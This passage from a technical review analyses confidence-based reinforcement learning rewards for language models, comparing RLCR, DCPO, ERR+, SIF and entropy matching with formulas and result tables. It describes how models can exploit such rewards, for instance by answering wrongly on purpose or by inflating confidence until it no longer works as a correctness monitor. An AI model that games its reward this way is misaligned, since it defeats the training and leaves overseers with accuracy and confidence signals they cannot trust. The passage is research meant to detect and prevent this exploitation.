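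A frozen copy of the starting model could also compute the confidence of the trained model's answers. Training couldn't narrow the copy's probabilities, which removes the problem in the table above. But a model trained to write text that is predictable under its own probabilities will probably write text that is also predictable under the copy's, so the copy's scores could rise for wrong answers too.

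## What keeps a confidence signal tied to correctness during training?

A reward computed from confidence alone can keep rising while accuracy falls, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If correct answers are available, the reward can directly compare the model's confidence with its correctness. Otherwise, researchers can only make the confidence reward harder to exploit, adjust the model's confidence after training, or stop training early.

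### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

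If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

Reporting a confidence $q$ other than $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, lowers the expected reward by $(p-q)^2$, so the model does best by reporting $p$. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

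The separate reward for correctness is essential because the Brier penalty alone would give a perfect score to a model that writes nonsense and reports zero confidence. Under that penalty, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1.

A reward can look reasonable and still have this flaw. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, reward confidence with

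$$(2c-1)(2q-1)$$

This is positive for confident right answers and for unconfident wrong ones. But its expected value, $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, is linear in $q$, so the best report is always 0 or 1, and a model that is right 60% of the time does best by reporting a confidence of 1.

The table shows the highest expected reward a model can earn under each rule by choosing its confidence. The logarithmic penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

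| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |
| (2c − 1)(2q − 1) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

RLCR is the only reward under which an honest attempt always earns more than a deliberately wrong answer. The *Guided by Gut* reward described earlier, $1 + C^4$ for a right answer and $1 - 10C^4$ for a wrong one, also favors extreme confidence values. Its expected value is $1 + C^4(11p - 10)$, which pushes confidence toward 1 when $p$ is above 10/11 and toward 0 when $p$ is below it.

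A short training run may never reach the extremes. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100 MATH-500 problems, with additional rewards for correct formatting and for avoiding sudden rises in entropy. On 100 other problems, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19. The model got only about a third of these problems right, so lowering its confidence in wrong answers would reduce ECE even if the reward was highest when that confidence was zero. The starting ECE is doubtful, however, because the paper also gives an average gap of 0.38 between confidence and correctness on individual answers, and ECE can't exceed that average if both figures come from the same answers.

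### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that had caused overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

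| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

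A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.37, so the RLVR model probably stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. It is a weak baseline because it was never trained to state its confidence. But prompting it to analyze its uncertainty first lowered ECE only to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward, not the prompt.

RLCR trains confidence stated in words and does not directly reward the model for keeping its internal signals informative. On HotpotQA, the ordinary RLVR model's answer-token probabilities, an internal signal, ranked answers best. Those probabilities were far too high overall, but a temperature fitted on labeled examples could correct much of that. On the other datasets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60. RLCR is therefore better seen as a way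 to train a second monitor than as a way to repair an internal one. The probe's weak result also suggests that a new correctness probe fitted after training may find little useful information.

The method needs known answers and longer responses, which averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 92 for RLVR. Leaving out the uncertainty analysis at test time cut the average to 113 tokens but raised expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.09.

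RLCR also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar questions. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and on datasets the model wasn't trained on, it sometimes gave several mutually exclusive answers to one question with confidences that added up to more than 1.

### When a calibration reward lowers accuracy

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid an incentive to answer wrongly. Let a right answer earn $f(q)$ and a wrong answer earn $g(q)$. For honesty to be best at every $p$, the expected reward must stop rising exactly at $q = p$:

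$$p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

When this holds, the expected reward for an honest report changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Improving accuracy therefore never lowers the expected reward if a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence.

For correctness minus $k$ times the Brier score, the difference is

$$f(q) - g(q) = 1 - k + 2kq$$

A right answer given with zero confidence earns $1-k$, so the penalty is safe up to $k=1$. At $k=2$, that answer earns −1, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A model that expects to be right less than half the time then does better by answering wrongly on purpose.

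Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent on HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and on two mathematics datasets, DeepMath and BigMath.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
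| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Some users might prefer that to a guess, but the model had also stopped attempting questions it could sometimes answer correctly.

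The theory explains only part of the results in the table. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on BigMath's hard problems, though the model solved only a third of them, but it wiped out accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems, most of which the model could have solved. Meeting the theory's conditions removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that training goes well. Another reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties, meets the conditions and still reached only 33.1% on DeepMath's easy problems.

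### Separate rewards for the answer and its confidence

Another approach is to keep the calibration reward away from the reasoning and answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training rewards the tokens before the marker for correctness and the confidence after it for calibration, with a separate advantage computed for each part. Since the calibration reward isn't applied to the answer's tokens, it can't directly encourage wrong answers.

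The method, DCPO, compares confidence with a target that mixes the result of the individual answer with the share of right answers in its group:

$$\text{target} = \lambda\,\bar{c} + (1-\lambda)\,c, \qquad R_{\text{conf}} = -\,|q - \text{target}|$$

Suppose three of eight answers are right and $\lambda = 0.5$. The group's accuracy is 0.375, so the target is 0.69 for the right answers and 0.19 for the wrong ones. The group average is less noisy than a single result, but it is the same for every attempt at a problem. With $\lambda = 1$, the model would learn which problems are hard but get no help telling its right attempts from its wrong ones.

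The absolute difference brings back the problem with extreme reports. With $\lambda = 0$, the reward is the one used by Zou and colleagues, apart from an added constant and a scale factor. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that is right 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right does best by reporting 0.8. Squaring the difference instead would make 0.6 the best report for any $\lambda$.

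Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO still did well, averaging 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over five mathematics benchmarks. Training with RLCR gave 56.5% and 0.139, so DCPO's advantage is mostly in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

They conclude that RLCR sacrifices accuracy for calibration. On AIME 2024 it scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. But AIME is a small test, and over all five benchmarks GRPO averaged 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, less than a point above RLCR. GRPO averaged 60.4% without that requirement, so much of the apparent loss in accuracy may come from asking the model to state its confidence. The evidence from code is stronger. RLCR scored 26.7% and 24.8% on two versions of LiveCodeBench, while GRPO scored 32.0% and 27.8%.

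DCPO still needs known answers, and it too trains only stated confidence. Ma and colleagues trained and tested within mathematics and within code, so their results don't show whether the calibration holds in other subjects.

### Confidence bonuses for right answers only

An internal signal can also serve as a bonus on top of a reward for correctness. ERR+, a method from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, rewards falls in token entropy during the reasoning. They found that correct reasoning traces have more and larger falls than incorrect ones. For a trace of $T$ tokens, the score is

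$$\text{ERR} = \frac{1}{\log(T+1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max\big(H_{t-1} - H_t - 0.01,\ 0\big)$$

A right answer earns $1 + 0.3 \times \text{ERR}$, capped at 1.5. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if the software can read it and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer therefore never earns more than a right one, however confident the model is, which prevents the most damaging error in Intuitor. A second training phase then favors right answers that are shorter than others to the same problem.

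Training on GSM8K raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on five benchmarks from 63.0% to 68.4% in the best of four runs. The mean across the four runs was 66.1%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO.

A bonus restricted to right answers can still favor a way of writing that works on easy problems and fails on hard ones. When Jiang and colleagues divided the score by $T$ instead of $\log(T+1)$, responses averaged 2,063 tokens instead of 5,450, and accuracy fell to 48.6%, far below that of the untrained model. Short reasoning probably worked better on the grade-school problems in GSM8K than on the competition problems in the tests.

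The published formula also doesn't explain the gain. After the first phase, the rewarded falls in a GSM8K trace added up to about 281 nats, and responses averaged 1,612 tokens. That gives a score of about 38 and a bonus of 11.4 before the cap, which is 0.5. Nearly every right answer would then earn exactly 1.5, so the bonus couldn't favor one over another. Either the code differs from the formula or the gain has another cause.

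Jiang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to raise its entropy just to lower it again. They found that total rises stayed about equal to total falls, but this would be true in any case, because the two can differ only by the gap between the first and last entropy values and the small 0.01 allowances. The entropy also changed direction less often, about 610 times per trace compared with 1,013 under GRPO, but responses had shortened from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens, so the rate per token was about the same. These checks can't rule out that the model exploited the bonus. The study evaluates accuracy and length, so it doesn't show whether the trained model's entropy became a better or worse guide to its mistakes.

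### Selective internal feedback, step by step

Lu and colleagues try to make self-certainty a safer reward without using any labels. Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), replaces the average over a response with a series of comparisons. With their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses to a problem and set aside any with fewer than 550 tokens.
2. Compute the self-certainty of every token, and sort each response's values from highest to lowest.
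3. Take ten windows of 100 values, spaced evenly from the top of the sorted list to the bottom, and average each window.
4. Compare the responses in pairs. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
5. Give a reward of 1 to each response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
6. Skip the problem if all the rewards are equal. Otherwise, update the model with GRPO.

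With eight eligible responses, a winner must beat six of the other seven, so at most three can win. A few extremely certain tokens can no longer decide the outcome, because they affect only the top windows. A response can still win through predictable padding, but the padding would have to fill most of the response to win eight windows. The minimum length removes any reward for very short answers, which were a common result of collapse in code.

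Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH for 115 steps and averaged their accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF figures below come from the last checkpoint, while those for the other methods come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.68 | 24.02 | 39.18 |
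| Intuitor | 24.91 | 34.48 | 43.46 |
| Vigor | 21.60 | 34.88 | 41.90 |
| TTRL | 27.07 | 35.56 | 43.72 |
| SIF | 26.17 | 39.19 | 45.29 |
| GRPO, known answers | 27.55 | 36.09 | 43.81 |

SIF beat Intuitor by 4.71 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by smaller margins on the other two models. Vigor, another label-free method from 2026, bases a response's reward on the size of the gradient it would produce in training, corrected for length. Vigor lowered accuracy on Llama, so replacing self-certainty with a different internal signal doesn't by itself solve the problem.

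SIF was also more stable than Vigor and Intuitor. Between the middle and the end of Qwen3-1.7B's training, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF, from 73.2% to 65.4% with Vigor, and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. A longer run might show a larger drop with SIF.

It is less clear which part of the method is responsible. In a 40-step test on five benchmarks, SIF averaged 47.2%. Without the windows and the minimum length it still averaged 46.8%, while Intuitor averaged 42.7%. With eight responses, that reduced version seems to reward the two with the highest average self-certainty, the same rule that ended at 6.14% accuracy in the longer MATH run described earlier. The windows and the minimum length may therefore matter mainly in longer training, which the 40-step test couldn't show.

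SIF needs little more computation than Intuitor, but it can't train a model on tasks whose answers are normally shorter than 550 tokens. It also doesn't address errors the model makes with consistently high confidence, because it still only compares one level of self-certainty with another.

### Can it really beat training with the true answers?

SIF scored 3.1 and 1.5 points higher than GRPO with known answers on the two Qwen models. Self-certainty can't carry more information about which answers are right than an answer key does, so the advantage must come from something else.

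The separate benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B offer a clue:

| Training | GSM8K | AIME | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 10.0 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, known answers | 88.2 | 14.6 | 40.5 |
| Intuitor | 82.9 | 15.2 | 44.3 |
| SIF | 83.6 | 17.3 | 46.7 |

Intuitor and SIF both did better than GRPO on competition problems but worse on grade-school ones, where they scored below the untrained model. Training seems to have changed how the model writes its solutions in a way that suits some tests and not others. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so a change in length or repetition alone could change the scores.

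SIF also gets a training signal from problems where all eight answers are right or all are wrong, while GRPO gets none. That gives SIF more updates in a short run. The two models where it wins are both from the Qwen family, which has shown large gains even from random rewards. On Llama, rewarding correct answers worked better. The result is good evidence that GRPO with a correctness reward had not improved these models as much as it could in 115 steps, but poor evidence that labels are unnecessary. A longer run with several seeds, no tight length limit and a random-reward control would be a fairer test.

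### Resetting confidence without new labels

If training has only made a model too confident overall, one can correct the level afterward. Sumit and colleagues do this by entropy matching, adapted from a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues:

1. Calibrate the starting model with a temperature fitted on labeled questions.
2. Record the average entropy of its calibrated predictions on a set of questions.
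3. After each round of training, find the temperature at which the new model's average entropy on those questions equals the recorded value.

Only the first step needs labels. In nearly every version of the self-training loop, the resulting expected calibration error (ECE) was within 0.01 of the ECE from refitting the temperature on labels. The exception was label smoothing, where the ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.081 from refitting. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference answers, the old temperature gave an ECE of 0.247, entropy matching gave 0.057, and refitting on labels gave 0.059.

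Entropy matching keeps the model about as unsure as it was at the start, which is reasonable only if its accuracy hasn't changed much. In these experiments accuracy hardly changed. But suppose a calibrated model starts out right 60% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 80%, matching the old entropy holds average confidence near 60%, about 20 points too low. If accuracy collapses to 10%, the same correction leaves confidence about 50 points too high, when a warning is needed most.

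Changing the temperature also does little to improve a poor ranking, so it can't restore a monitor that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Sumit and colleagues therefore combined entropy matching with focal loss, which improves the ranking during training. Compared with standard training followed by entropy matching, the combination raised AUROC from 0.699 to 0.750 and left ECE about the same (0.094, compared with 0.090). They tested it on multiple-choice questions and without any confidence reward, so how well it would work after Intuitor or TTRL is unknown.

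### A short confidence phase before verifiable rewards

Since confidence rewards often help at first, they could serve as a warm-up before training with an outside check. In the code experiments described earlier, GRPO with test cases did about as well after 50 steps of self-certainty training as it did without it, but clearly worse after 105 steps.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the warm-up brings no significant improvement. It might still reduce the amount of labeled training needed. GRPO from scratch reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 steps with test cases, while the run that followed the 50-step warm-up reached 15.1% after 40 such steps. Comparing the warmed-up run with a from-scratch run stopped at 40 steps would show whether the warm-up helped.

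The main risk is stopping too late, because the confidence reward keeps rising while performance declines. Knowing when to switch requires a small set of labeled problems or another sign, such as answers getting shorter. Training on only a few dozen problems can delay collapse, but the model also changes less. Jin and colleagues recommend working to obtain verifiable rewards, for instance by building environments that can test a model's work, and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training.

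### Checking the answer instead

Solutions to some tasks can be checked without an answer key, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one. In Countdown, a player might have to reach 128 using 3, 7, 25 and 50 once each. There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, though many are equivalent. Checking that $25 \times 7 - 50 + 3 = 128$ takes three steps of arithmetic.

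He et al. used Countdown to test self-verification, in which the reward comes from the model's check of its own answer instead of from its confidence. They present the result as preliminary evidence that such rewards may avoid the limits of confidence rewards. This is plausible because a model that confidently writes $25 \times 7 - 50 = 128$ can find the mistake by redoing the subtraction, whereas rewarding its confidence in that line would reinforce the mistake.

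The protection depends on the check being reliable. If the model being trained also does the checking, it may make the same mistake twice or gradually learn to approve more of its own answers. A short program can check Countdown exactly, which turns the task into ordinary training with verifiable rewards. But a program can't check most essays, medical advice or legal arguments, and a model's check of those is another judgment that can be wrong.

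Even a perfect check of the model's answers wouldn't keep its confidence informative, because the check rewards right answers but doesn't stop confidence from rising on wrong ones, as happened in the RLVR runs on HotpotQA. Anyone using confidence as a monitor after such training would still need labeled examples to calibrate it and to test whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones.
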